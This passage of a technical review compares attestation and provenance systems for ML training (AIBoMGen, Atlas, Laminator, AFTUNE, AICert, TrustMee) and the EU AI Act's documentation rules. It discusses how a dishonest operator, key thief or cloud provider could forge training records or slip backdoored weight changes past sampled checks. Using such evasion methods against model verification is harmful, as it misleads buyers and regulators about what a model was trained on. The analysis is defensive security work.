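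The same organisation watches the run and signs the record, so AIBoMGen is only as neutral an observer as its operator.

Suppose the firm is one of the cloud company's largest customers. The firm trains on the scraped patient records, and the cloud company makes the worker list the licensed dataset in the link file instead, to keep the contract. The signatures are genuine and the licensed files are in storage with the right hashes, so all four endpoints report success. The hospital couldn't discover the lie from the record. It would have to hear from an employee or have someone replay the training.

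Vandendriessche and colleagues analyse malicious inputs, tampering with the process or the finished files, and unauthorised access. They explicitly exclude unknown flaws in the platform, and they do not analyse an operator who falsifies records on purpose. They suggest including hashes of the platform's own code in the AIBOM, which could expose a change made by an intruder but not one made by a dishonest operator, who would enter the expected hashes.

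Outsiders can check open-source code for mistakes, but they can't tell from it which code an operator is running. The firm could install its own copy of AIBoMGen, alter it and sign records with its own key. Its AIBOMs would differ from an independent operator's only in the key. The hospital therefore has to know whose key it is checking and what that organisation stands to gain from the sale.

Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest a consumer protection agency as a backer but don't explain what it would do. It might inspect the cloud company and punish it for false records. That would make lying riskier, but the hospital would still rely on the company between inspections. Giving the agency the signing key wouldn't achieve much if the company still ran the workers, because the agency would sign whatever the workers reported.

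The hospital would get an independent observer if the agency ran the workers itself. The agency would then need its own GPUs and specialists, and the firm would have to upload its data and model to a government body. This seems feasible for small fine-tuning jobs in regulated fields like medicine, but hard to imagine for the largest training runs.

### One signing key for every customer

AIBoMGen signs all its records with a single key pair. Anyone who stole the private key could attach a misleadingly favorable AIBOM to any model, in any customer's name. The hospital's first three checks would still pass, because they depend on the signature and on hashes that the thief can compute.

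The fourth check might expose a crude forgery, because the platform would look in its storage for files it never had. A thief who was also a customer could probably get around this. The firm could run one job on the patient records and another on the licensed data, so that the platform stored all the files. It could then forge a record that paired the licensed dataset with the model trained on the patient records.

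Once the theft was discovered, the platform would have to replace the key. Verifiers could no longer trust old records by their signatures alone, because the thief could put any date on a forgery. Honest customers might therefore have to repeat their training jobs to get new records.

Vandendriessche and colleagues propose keeping the key in a hardware security module, which signs data without letting anyone copy the key, and replacing the key regularly. The module makes the key much harder to steal, and regular replacement limits how many records depend on any one key. An intruder who controlled a worker could still send false records to the module for signing, but only until the operator removed the intruder.

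Another proposal is to give each customer or project its own key, so that a leak would affect only one customer. But in the paper's version, each approved organisation controls its own private key and registers the public key with the platform. In the hospital's case that organisation would be the firm, which could then sign a record of a job that never took place. The hospital would have to trust the firm again, unless the platform also signed every record with its own key. It would be safer for the platform to keep a separate key for each customer.

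The paper also lists Sigstore and its public log, Rekor, as future additions. A log would establish the date by which each record existed, so records from before a theft would remain credible. It would help little against a dishonest operator, who could enter a false record as easily as a true one, but it would make it harder for the operator to quietly replace that record later.

Only an enclave around the worker would directly guard against a dishonest operator. The platform could add the enclave's hardware attestations to the same AIBOM format, and the hospital could then check which worker program had run without trusting the cloud company, though it would have to trust the chip's maker. Vandendriessche and colleagues hope that enclaves would also let customers run more of their own code, but somebody would again have to read that code, because an attestation shows which program ran,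 not whether it is harmless.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Vandendriessche and colleagues write that laws such as the AI Act "now require strict documentation", and that AIBOMs let organisations show that they comply. The first claim was only partly true in January 2026. The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The duties for high-risk systems had not started, and the EU has since postponed them.

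*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and set the new dates. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. If the hospital's model is part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, the later date would normally apply. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though special rules apply to systems that public authorities use.

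The AI Act's duties for medical devices could still shrink. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where most of its rules don't apply directly, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains. The July 2026 amendment didn't move them, but it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection and the AI Act's requirements, including documentation, can be limited.

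The second claim, about demonstrating compliance, depends on what the documentation must contain. Article 11 refers to a list in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which the amendment did not change. An AIBoMGen record would supply part of it:

| Annex IV requires | AIBoMGen could supply | The firm would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Development steps, including use of pre-trained models | Settings and the starting model's hash | Earlier and later stages |
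| Computing resources | Resource use during the job | Any computing done elsewhere |
| Origin and selection of training data | Hashes of the dataset files | Where the data came from, and how the firm selected, labelled and cleaned it |
| Validation and testing | Metrics from the run | Full test reports, including possible discriminatory effects |
| Cybersecurity measures | Vulnerability scan of the container image | Protection of the finished system |
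| Human oversight, risk management and monitoring after sale | Nothing | All of it |

So an AIBOM could be good evidence for several entries, but it falls well short of demonstrating compliance. Smaller companies may give the same information in a simplified form, which assessors must accept. Official technical standards might give AIBOMs a defined role. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

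Annex IV doesn't mention hashes or an outside signer. The only signatures it requires are those of the people responsible for the test reports. The firm could meet the documentation duty with documents it wrote itself, although an outside assessor might read them. If the hospital wants an AIBOM signed by an independent platform, it will have to ask for one in its contract.

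## Atlas and Laminator: training inside hardware enclaves

With AIBoMGen, the hospital has to trust what the cloud company's software reports about itself. A hardware enclave lets the hospital check which software was running, using a key that the cloud company never holds. Atlas and Laminator both produce training records this way. Atlas tracks a model from raw data to deployment, while Laminator produces separate signed statements about things like a model's training data or accuracy.

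### How an enclave proves what it ran

Intel's SGX enclaves each protect a single program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Virtual machines suit training better because developers can run their usual software unchanged. But they put far more code inside the protected area, and a flaw anywhere in that code could let an attacker in. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a platform that isolates individual components to reduce this risk.

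As Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues explain in *PAL\*M* (2026), a virtual machine protected by TDX proves what it is running as follows:

1. The cloud company's host software starts the virtual machine. From then on, the processor prevents the host from reading or changing the machine's memory.
2. Intel's TDX module measures the virtual machine's contents during start-up.
3. The training program asks for a report and hands over some data of its own to go in it, such as the hashes of the dataset and the finished model. The processor combines this with the measurement and adds a keyed checksum.
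4. The report travels through the host to another Intel component, the quoting enclave. This uses the checksum to make sure that the host has not altered the report, then signs it. Intel's term for the signed report is a quote.
5. The hospital checks the signature and the certificates behind it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) traces them from the key that signs the quote, through a key tied to the individual machine, to a certificate service run by Intel.
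6. The hospital compares the measurement with the one it expects.

Intel's module takes its measurement before any training data arrives, so the measurement covers only the program. The program has to hash the data itself, and the hospital can trust those hashes only if it knows what the program does. If the firm wrote a program that hashed a licensed dataset but trained on stolen records, the quote would still be genuine even though its statement about the training data was false.

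Somebody therefore has to read the program's source code, build it and publish the resulting measurement. If the firm writes the program and also tells the hospital which measurement to expect, a match proves very little.

### Adding the GPU

Most training happens on GPUs, which the main processor's own protection doesn't reach. NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode since its H100 chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), this mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

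The GPU proves its identity in much the same way as the processor. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each chip during manufacture. At start-up, the chip derives a second key from its secret and from measurements of its firmware. It signs its reports with this second key. A checking program in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, in case somebody has tampered with the GPU's driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificates have been revoked. Finally, it compares the measurements in the report with reference values from NVIDIA.

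The hospital now has two reports and needs to know that they belong to the same job. Otherwise the cloud company could show it a report from a genuine GPU and train on a different one. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines, puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for the whole machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places NVIDIA's report in the data field of the Intel quote, so that one signature covers both. Chantasantitam and colleagues also include evidence of the key exchange between the virtual machine and the GPU, which ties the later traffic to the GPU that passed the check.

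Intel's signature on such a quote shows only that the virtual machine supplied that particular NVIDIA report. Intel isn't vouching for the GPU, so the hospital still has to check NVIDIA's signature, and it must now trust both chip makers.

Users have to take NVIDIA's security partly on trust, because most of its system is closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic. On an H100, they found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying control data readable. An attacker who controlled the host could change some of this data to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which might affect a computation's result. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They describe this as a possible weakness and do not show an attack that alters a training run.

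### Atlas: a signed record for every stage

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a framework designed at Intel Labs, and Intel also makes the prototype's processors. The firm training the model would still use the cloud company's machines, but an added program, the attestation client, would monitor each stage of the work.

When a stage takes in a file, the client hashes it and has a verification service check it. The training code runs inside a TDX virtual machine while the client records the settings and the changes to the weights. At the end of the stage, the client hashes the outputs and signs a record of the whole transformation with a key that the enclave generated.

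Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. The record of the fine-tuning run would point to the record of the data cleaning, and so on back to the raw files. If the firm had secretly trained its starting model outside Atlas, the chain would stop at that model, and the hospital could refuse the fine-tuned one. AIBoMGen doesn't yet link its records in this way.

The records go into an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which checks each record's signature and measurements before accepting it. To verify a model, the verification service checks who signed the records and whether the hashes match the expected ones. It then examines the enclave evidence and follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

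Spoczynski and colleagues tested their prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One used a version of BERT, an early language model, and covered every stage from the pre-trained model to deployment. The other used BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions based on two models of about two billion parameters each. It ran on Intel Xeon processors.

Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mainly because of the time spent writing records. Storing earlier results and checking several items in parallel cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these measurements preliminary. They give no running times or dataset sizes, and nobody tried to cheat the system, so the case studies mainly show that Atlas can work with real training pipelines.

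AIBoMGen describes Atlas as hard to fit into existing pipelines. The Atlas prototype connects to Kubeflow, a common open-source tool for managing machine-learning jobs, and the two pipelines needed no major changes, so the complaint seems too strong for a team that already uses Kubeflow. The other complaint, about formats, is fairer, because Atlas writes its records in C2PA, a format that photographers and news organisations use to document where images come from.

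### What Atlas takes on trust

Atlas treats the firm, the cloud company and model-sharing sites as possible cheats. It relies on several others:

- **The hardware.** Spoczynski and colleagues assume that it works correctly and has no known vulnerabilities. They exclude side channels and physical attacks, although the cloud company keeps the machines in its own buildings.
- **The key infrastructure.** Verifiers need a reliable way to find out which organisation owns which key, and each organisation has to keep its keys safe.
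- **The log's operator.** The operator also maintains the list of expected hashes. If it listed an altered training program as the correct one, the altered program would pass.
- **The verifiers.** They have to apply the checks properly and publish what they found.

Spoczynski and colleagues expect independent parties or model vendors to run the log. In the hospital's case, the vendor is the firm. If the firm ran the log, it would decide which hashes count as correct for its own model, so the hospital should insist on an independent operator.

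The prototype's verifier has a similar problem. To keep the implementation simple, the researchers put it in the attestation client's "sidecar", a helper program that runs beside the training job on the cloud company's system. The same component therefore writes the records and checks them. The hospital would need its own verifier that reads the records from the log.

Spoczynski and colleagues also write that the log makes it possible to detect undeclared data, but this works only for data that enters through a monitored stage. Like AIBoMGen, Atlas can't detect whether the firm mixed patient records into its files beforehand. The paper also leaves full GPU attestation and training across several machines to future work, so the prototype could not yet verify most large fine-tuning jobs.

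### Laminator: model cards that a buyer can check

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, set out to replace model cards that developers write themselves with ones that a buyer can verify. Their prototype uses SGX, though the design should work with any enclave that supports remote attestation. It has four kinds of enclave:

- The dataset enclave calculates statistics about the training data, such as the ratio of men to women, and signs them together with the dataset's hash.
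- The training enclave trains the model and signs a "proof of training", with hashes of the dataset, the settings, the model's architecture and the finished model.
- The metric enclave measures accuracy, fairness, or robustness against inputs designed to fool the model.
- The inference enclave ties a particular answer to the model and the question that produced it.

The hospital can combine these statements by matching hashes. If the proof of training and the accuracy statement contain the same model hash, the accuracy figure applies to the model produced by that training run.

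The firm sends the hospital an "assertion bundle" of enclave statements and certificates from outside organisations. The hospital's software first checks that each quote is valid and matches the statement that came with it. It then looks up the enclave's measurement in a list of approved enclaves, which includes a template for the statements allowed from each one. For example, an enclave approved for calculating gender ratios can't certify a model's accuracy. Finally, the software merges the accepted statements into a model card.

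In the prototype, the researchers wrote the list of approved enclaves into the verifier by hand. In a deployed system, an endorser would have to examine each enclave's program and certify what it may attest to. The hospital depends heavily on this endorser, because a careless endorser could approve a program that hashes one dataset and trains on another.

Laminator's finished card uses the same metadata format as model cards on Hugging Face. AIBoMGen's objection that Laminator's format can't be read outside its own tools therefore looks weak, at least for the finished card.

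Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time, for a tiny model that trained in 11 seconds. For an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters, they added 1.4 seconds to a run of almost 11 hours. Computing dataset statistics took up to 2% longer. Signing every answer from a finished model added between 39% and 3,955% to the response time, because a small model can answer in less time than the enclave needs to sign.

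However, these figures compare Laminator with the same job in the same enclave, so they leave out the slowdown from using an enclave and from training without a GPU. Those 11 hours of training covered ten passes through about 12,000 very small images, which an ordinary GPU could probably do in minutes.

### Hashing a dataset that does not fit in memory

Chantasantitam and colleagues, including three of Laminator's designers, used TDX and an H100 to extend the approach to language models. Their main difficulty was the size of the training data. Laminator reads a file into protected memory and hashes it there, but a large dataset has to stay on a disk that the host controls. After the program hashes the licensed data, the host could swap in other records before training.

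Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would change with the order. The researchers use a multiset hash instead. It turns each record into a number *h* and multiplies the numbers together in a finite field:

*H* = *h*(record 1, 1) × *h*(record 2, 2) × … × *h*(record *n*, *n*)

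The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Each factor also includes the record's position in the dataset, so if the program requests record 5 and the host supplies record 9, the final value will be wrong. Another enclave statement can link this value to the dataset's ordinary hash, which the hospital is more likely to have.

The method added less than 11% to the running time of common operations such as fine-tuning, but it slowed jobs with little computation more. Calculating statistics for a collection of books stored on disk took 577 minutes with hashing and 332 minutes without it. When the same data fitted into protected memory, hashing added only a few seconds.

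### A true record of the wrong data

With a flawless proof of training, the hospital knows that a program it recognises read a dataset with a certain hash and produced the model on its server. It still doesn't know what the dataset contains or whether the firm had a right to use it.

Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. An enclave can confirm that the program used this method, but a bug in the program could still ruin the privacy protection.

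An enclave can verify some facts about the contents, because Laminator can attest any property that somebody can express in Python code. The hospital could have a script search the training data for the hospital's test questions and report only the number of matches. This would expose a firm that trained on the test, without showing the hospital the data. A search for stolen patient records would be harder, since the script's author would have to specify what to look for.

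No script can determine whether the firm has a licence. Duddu and colleagues say an outside certifier has to vouch for the origin of data, and they name such certifiers as a second root of trust beside the chip's maker. A data supplier could sign a statement that it licensed the firm a dataset with a certain hash. If the hospital demanded such a certificate for every input, the firm couldn't mix scraped records into a licensed file, because the file's hash would no longer match the certificate.

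Cleaning the data also changes its hash, so the firm would have to clean it inside an enclave too. Atlas and PAL\*M can record this step and link the cleaned data to the original. This would give the hospital good evidence that the firm used no undeclared data, but the hospital would still have to trust the supplier, which might have sold records it had no right to sell.

A certificate also doesn't reveal a poor choice of program. The firm could run an approved metric enclave on an unusually easy test set and receive a genuine certificate of high accuracy. Duddu and colleagues suggest certifying test sets too, but the hospital would still have to judge whether a certified test set resembles its own patients.

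### One broken chip

A leaked attestation key from a single chip could affect more people than AIBoMGen's platform key, which puts one platform's customers at risk. The thief could sign a quote for any program and any dataset, and every verifier that accepts all genuine Intel machines would accept it. The firm itself could do this if it bought a server and managed to extract the key.

This worry is realistic, since the Foreshadow attack extracted keys from SGX in 2018. Duddu and colleagues cite the attack but leave the protection of such keys to the manufacturers. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once somebody discovers the theft, but until then a forged record looks the same as a real one.

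### What confidential training costs

The published figures for overhead measure quite different things:

| Source | Setup | Compared with | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Atlas | Not stated | Less than 8% longer |
| Duddu and colleagues | Laminator's hashing and signing | Same job in the same enclave | At most 0.32% longer |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Hashing and signing for language models | Same job in a TDX machine | Less than 11% longer |

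None of these clearly isolates the enclave's overhead. For GPUs, that overhead once looked prohibitive. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that each training step took 8.68 times as long on average on four protected NVIDIA GPUs as on unprotected ones. For GPT-2-XL, a fairly small language model by current standards, it took 41.6 times as long. The slowdown arose because GPUs constantly exchange results during training, and the system had to encrypt and check every message. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold.

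Newer hardware has changed how much protection slows training. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran training and inference (running a finished model) on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, testing each job with and without protection. With protection, a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. The increase was 11% for a model of similar size that uses only some of its parameters at a time.

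The whole difference came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the calculations ran at normal speed. The increase rose to 24% when the researchers trained the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers, because these make the calculations faster and so the traffic took up a greater share of each step. Well-configured inference was about 1–3% slower, but standard software without the necessary changes could lose 30–40%.

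So the slowdown from an enclave is no longer a good reason to avoid one for a job that fits on a single modern machine. A fine-tuning job on one GPU might slow down even less, because it has no traffic between GPUs, though Asad and Grunseid didn't test one. They also didn't measure attestation, start-up time or training across several machines. Training across several machines could slow down a lot, because confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between GPUs and the network that the largest training runs depend on.

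### AFTUNE: checking samples in an enclave afterwards

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that trains on ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave only to check parts of the work later. It is designed for customers who fine-tune a proprietary model through a cloud service and never see the weights.

AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. During training, the provider saves the values that pass between neighbouring blocks, along with the weights and the optimiser's state at certain points, and sends hashes of this data to the customer. If the provider later changes the saved data, it will no longer match the hashes.

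The customer then chooses some blocks to check. An enclave on an ordinary processor loads only those layers, repeats their steps and compares the results with the saved values, allowing for small rounding differences between processors. Each block starts from values that its neighbours produced, so the checks form a chain that begins with the customer's own data and the base-model hash that the provider published in advance.

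This lets an enclave with 16 gigabytes of memory check a model far too large to fit inside it. For Llama-3.1-8B, saving and hashing made training 21% slower in the default configuration. A run on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds and produced 146 gigabytes of temporary data, and the enclave needed about 48 seconds to check each block. Checking every block would take one enclave well over an hour, so the customer would normally check a sample or use several enclaves at once.

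If the provider alters *k* of *N* blocks and the customer checks *m* at random, the chance of missing every altered block is roughly (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*. Ten checks have about a 65% chance of finding an altered block if the provider altered 100 of 1,000, but only a 1% chance if it altered one. Jin and colleagues suggest that a customer worried about poisoned data should check the first layers at every step. That would catch such an attack much more reliably, but in a 32-layer model with four layers per block, it requires checking an eighth of the run.

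The allowance for rounding differences could also let the provider cheat. Jin and colleagues tried to plant backdoors and wrong answers by changing the weights, and found that a change had to be far larger than the rounding differences to succeed. But they changed all the weights at once, and a provider might do better by spreading a change over many steps, each small enough to pass.

Jin and colleagues justify their design partly by noting that training a mid-sized image model entirely inside an enclave on an ordinary processor took about 31 times as long as training it on an unprotected GPU. But AFTUNE's 21% overhead is no improvement over training on a protected Blackwell GPU. Its advantage is that the training hardware needs no enclave, which matters for older GPUs and for other makers' chips that lack one.

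AFTUNE also protects a different party. It assumes that the customer supplies honest data and the provider may cheat, so it would help the firm check the cloud company. The hospital could use it only if the firm let the hospital choose the blocks and see the results. The hospital would then have good evidence that the training took place as recorded, but the chain would still begin with whatever data the firm had supplied.

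## AICert and TRACE: dependence on particular machines and clouds

AICert also trains models on GPUs that have no enclave. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to record which software the machine loaded, what went into the training and what came out, instead of checking samples of the work afterwards. Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute announced it in July 2024 as a proof of concept. Most servers already have a TPM, so this approach seems to provide hardware-signed records without the special processors that Atlas and Laminator need. But AICert runs only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft also supplies the TPM.

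### How a TPM builds up a measurement

A TPM keeps measurements in numbered slots called platform configuration registers (PCRs). A program can only extend a register, not write a value to it directly. To extend a register, the TPM joins the new measurement to the register's current value, hashes the two together and stores the result in the register.

Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine loads two programs, first a boot loader with hash *a* and then the core of the operating system with hash *b*. The register changes twice:

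*R*₁ = hash(0 followed by *a*)

*R*₂ = hash(*R*₁ followed by *b*)

The TPM keeps only *R*₂, which depends on both programs and on their order. A verifier who knows the correct values of *a* and *b* can calculate *R*₂ and compare it with the TPM's value.

If somebody replaces the boot loader with a malicious one, the firmware measures it before running it, so the register holds a wrong value before the malicious program starts. That program can extend the register again, but finding a measurement that brings the register to *R*₂ isn't feasible with a good hash function. Restarting the machine resets the register, but then the firmware measures the boot loader again.

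When a verifier asks for the results, the TPM signs a statement of the registers' current values, called a quote. The verifier still has to trust whatever takes the first measurement, because rigged firmware could record the hash of the genuine boot loader and run a different boot loader.

### From a configuration file to a certificate

AICert uses some registers for the machine's software and others for the training job. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes these steps:

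1. The firm writes a configuration file for Axolotl, an open-source tool for fine-tuning language models. The file names the starting model, the dataset and the settings.
2. AICert rents a virtual machine on Azure and starts it from a fixed system image. The measurements of the firmware, the operating system and AICert's own software go into the lower-numbered registers.
3. AICert's server program records the hash of its own certificate in register 15. This ties the program that the firm is connected to to the measured machine.
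4. The server records the hashes of the inputs in register 14.
5. Axolotl trains the model in a container.
6. The server hashes the finished weights and records the result in register 8.
7. The server requests a signed quote covering all the registers and returns it to the firm as part of a certificate.

The TPM stores only hashes. As with an enclave, the link between the data hash in register 14 and the weights hash in register 8 depends on the program that recorded them, which the lower registers identify.

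Axolotl can use only what the server collected beforehand, according to Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the project's code repository, because the container has no outside connection during training. The firewall rules are part of the system image, so anyone who loosened them would change register 4, and the firm's software would refuse to connect. The inputs the server collected are therefore close to the complete list that SLSA left for a future version. AICert can also fine-tune language models, which AIBoMGen's prototype can't.

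The certificate also includes a figure for computing power, which AICert takes from the training library. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* points out that this is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's top speed by the length of the run. The figure would make it harder for the firm to misstate the size of this job.

AICert's checking tool compares the software registers with known values. For example, registers 12 and 13 must be zero, because any other value would mean that somebody had added start-up options or system extensions. Registers 8, 14 and 15 differ from job to job, so the hospital has to compare those hashes by hand.

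As with an enclave, the known values shouldn't come from the firm. The script that builds the system image generates them, so the hospital should run that script itself or have an auditor run it.

A smaller weakness is AICert's use of SHA-1 hashes to identify some inputs. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A firm that prepares its own dataset might therefore be able to make two versions with the same hash and show the auditor the harmless one. Using a newer hash function for every input would solve this.

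### A prototype that stopped early

Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the prototype requires an Azure account and Azure's GPUs, works only with data publicly available online, and covers fine-tuning but not training from scratch. They also acknowledge that no third party has audited it or tested its robustness, and that it doesn't look for poisoned models or data.

The restriction to public data rules out the firm in the example, which presumably isn't allowed to put its licensed medical records online. A later version could load private files and record their hashes in the same way, so the restriction doesn't seem inherent to the method.

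Mithril says AICert doesn't slow training down. That is plausible, because the TPM handles only a few hashes before and after the run, and nothing encrypts the traffic to the GPU.

Development of AICert seems to have stopped. The public code was last changed on 25 June 2024, a month before the announcement, and had not changed again by May 2025. In August 2025, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still listed AICert as under development and unsuitable for production. Sifted reported that H Company, a French start-up that builds AI agents, had bought Mithril Security, partly for its security specialists. Aguirre and Millet had planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs next, then other cloud companies.

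### Who stands behind the virtual TPM

Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* names the TPM as the root of trust, and the project's documentation calls TPMs "secure hardware components". That description fits a physical TPM, but a rented virtual machine normally has no security chip to itself, so AICert uses a virtual TPM, a program that does the same job.

On an ordinary Azure machine, Microsoft provides this program and runs it in a secure environment that no virtual machine can reach. That protects the program from the firm, which controls the virtual machine, but not from Microsoft, which controls the computer underneath. Microsoft's *Trusted launch FAQs* traces the certificate for the virtual TPM's key up to Microsoft's own root certificate authority, the "Azure Virtual TPM Root Certificate Authority 2023". No chip maker's signature appears in that chain.

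AICert's default machine is ordinary in this sense. It has an NVIDIA A100, an older GPU with no confidential mode. Its root of trust on this machine is therefore Microsoft, although Aguirre and Millet describe the project as hardware-based. Mithril's technical overview explicitly states that the cloud provider "is trusted".

A TPM also doesn't protect the machine's memory. If someone at Microsoft, or an intruder with the same access, changed the training data in memory after the server had hashed it, the registers would still show the original hash.

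AICert is therefore closer to AIBoMGen than to Atlas because, like AIBoMGen, it requires the hospital to trust the platform. It still has an advantage over AIBoMGen, whose operator can simply enter a false dataset hash. Microsoft would have to tamper with a security component that it provides to customers in general, and it has little reason to do that for one small firm. The arrangement would be much weaker if Microsoft had trained the model itself.

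Someone who stole one virtual TPM's key could forge quotes from that virtual machine, but with Microsoft's certificate authority key they could forge quotes from any number of Azure machines that don't exist.

### What a confidential machine changes

Azure also rents confidential virtual machines, which use AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Their virtual TPM runs inside the virtual machine, in memory that the processor protects from the host, as Microsoft explains for the AMD version. The virtual TPM is in a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system.

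Microsoft's design combines two signed statements. The processor signs a hardware report that contains a measurement of the paravisor and a hash covering the virtual TPM's public key. The virtual TPM then signs an ordinary quote with the matching private key. The hospital can check the report with AMD's or Intel's certificates, confirm that the key belongs to the measured paravisor, and use that key to check the quote.

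| | Ordinary Azure machine | Confidential Azure machine |
|---|---|---|
| Where the virtual TPM runs | Outside the virtual machine | Inside it, in protected memory |
| Who signs for its key | Microsoft | Microsoft, and the processor through its report |
| Can the host change the training data in memory? | Yes | Not if the processor's protection works |
| Microsoft software the hospital must trust | The host software and the virtual TPM | The paravisor, including the virtual TPM |

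This would considerably improve AICert. Microsoft could no longer produce a convincing false record just by issuing a certificate, because the hospital would also ask for the processor's report. But Microsoft would still have written the paravisor, so someone independent would have to examine that software.

The hospital doesn't have to rely on Microsoft to check the evidence either. Azure's own attestation service checks it by default, but Intel has a service that can check virtual TPM evidence from Azure's TDX machines (Intel, 2025).

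### What ties a record to one vendor

A hospital that buys models from several firms would receive records from different processors and clouds. It would need different software and data to check each one:

- **Report formats.** Intel and AMD each use their own binary format. NVIDIA's GPUs use another protocol, and Azure wraps the processor's report in TPM evidence.
- **Certificate chains.** AMD, Intel and NVIDIA certify their own chips, and Microsoft certifies Azure's virtual TPMs. These certificates also expire. One of the intermediate certificates that Microsoft publishes for virtual TPMs ran out in November 2025, so checking an older record requires some proof of when the TPM signed it.
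- **Reference values.** The same software can produce different measurements on different machines. AICert's build script generates one set of expected values for Azure and another for QEMU, a program that simulates a computer for local tests. A move to another cloud would probably require a third.
- **Revocation data.** Each vendor publishes its own information about withdrawn keys and outdated firmware. A verifier without a current copy might accept a chip that its maker no longer vouches for.
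- **Accelerator support.** An enclave protects GPU training only if the GPU has a compatible confidential mode. A TPM works with any GPU because it records only the software that the machine loads, but it gives no protection during the run.

Even two machines with the same kind of processor may need different checks. A talk at FOSDEM (2026), a conference for open-source developers, compared AMD's SEV-SNP on four clouds. Azure supplied the evidence through its virtual TPM, while Amazon, Google and the Japanese company Sakura used AMD's own interface. The clouds also differed in their signing keys and in how much customers could change the start-up settings.

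Azure's virtual TPM reduces dependence on particular machines because customers use the same interface on Intel and AMD hardware, but that interface belongs to one cloud company. A training system built around a single hardware vendor's enclave depends on that vendor instead, which is the lock-in that Vandendriessche and colleagues wanted to avoid in AIBoMGen.

### TrustMee: the checking code comes with the evidence

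Most verifiers handle the different formats with a separate module for each platform. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has 11. It treats TDX on Azure and TDX on a bare machine as two platforms, and does the same for AMD's SEV-SNP. Its modules run with full access to the verifier and read files that an attacker may have prepared, so a bug in one could let the attacker falsify results for every platform. Operators therefore have a reason to support few platforms.

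Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, propose that the machine under examination supply the checking code together with its evidence. The code is a component in WebAssembly, a format that web browsers use to run programs from strangers safely. A check has four steps:

1. The machine sends its evidence with the component, or with a reference that lets the verifier download it.
2. The verifier hashes the component and notes who signed it.
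3. The component runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from the rest of the verifier. It reads the evidence, checks the vendor's signature and certificates, and returns the contents in a common form.
4. The verifier compares the contents with the expected values, checks that its policy allows this component, and signs the result.

The firm being checked supplies the component that examines its evidence, so it could send one that approves everything, and the verifier would run it. But the result would include the component's hash and signer, and a policy that accepts only Intel's component for Intel evidence would reject it. The verifier also has to choose the policy independently of what the component reports. If it applied the Intel policy whenever a component reported Intel evidence, a false component could control which policy was applied.

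The researchers built components for SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX and added them to Trustee. Checking AMD evidence took 3.67 times as long as with Trustee's own module. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, the check took 1.47 times as long, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. The Intel checks were 3.3% and 6.7% faster than Trustee's own, but only because the researchers had switched to a faster library. With the same library in both, the sandbox made the checks about three times slower. These delays might matter to a service that checks every new connection, but they matter less to a hospital that checks a training record perhaps once per model.

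TrustMee makes the verifier's software portable. The hospital could accept a new processor as soon as somebody published a component for it, without installing a new verifier. Almost everything else still depends on the vendor. The vendor's key signs the evidence, and the component needs the vendor's certificates and revocation data. The vendor, or a project that the hospital trusts, also has to write the component correctly. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that TrustMee can't detect an approved component that misreads its platform's evidence, and they leave others to decide which signers to trust.

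The sandbox itself could fail. The compiler TrustMee uses has had two known flaws, disclosed in 2021 and 2023, that might have let a program escape.

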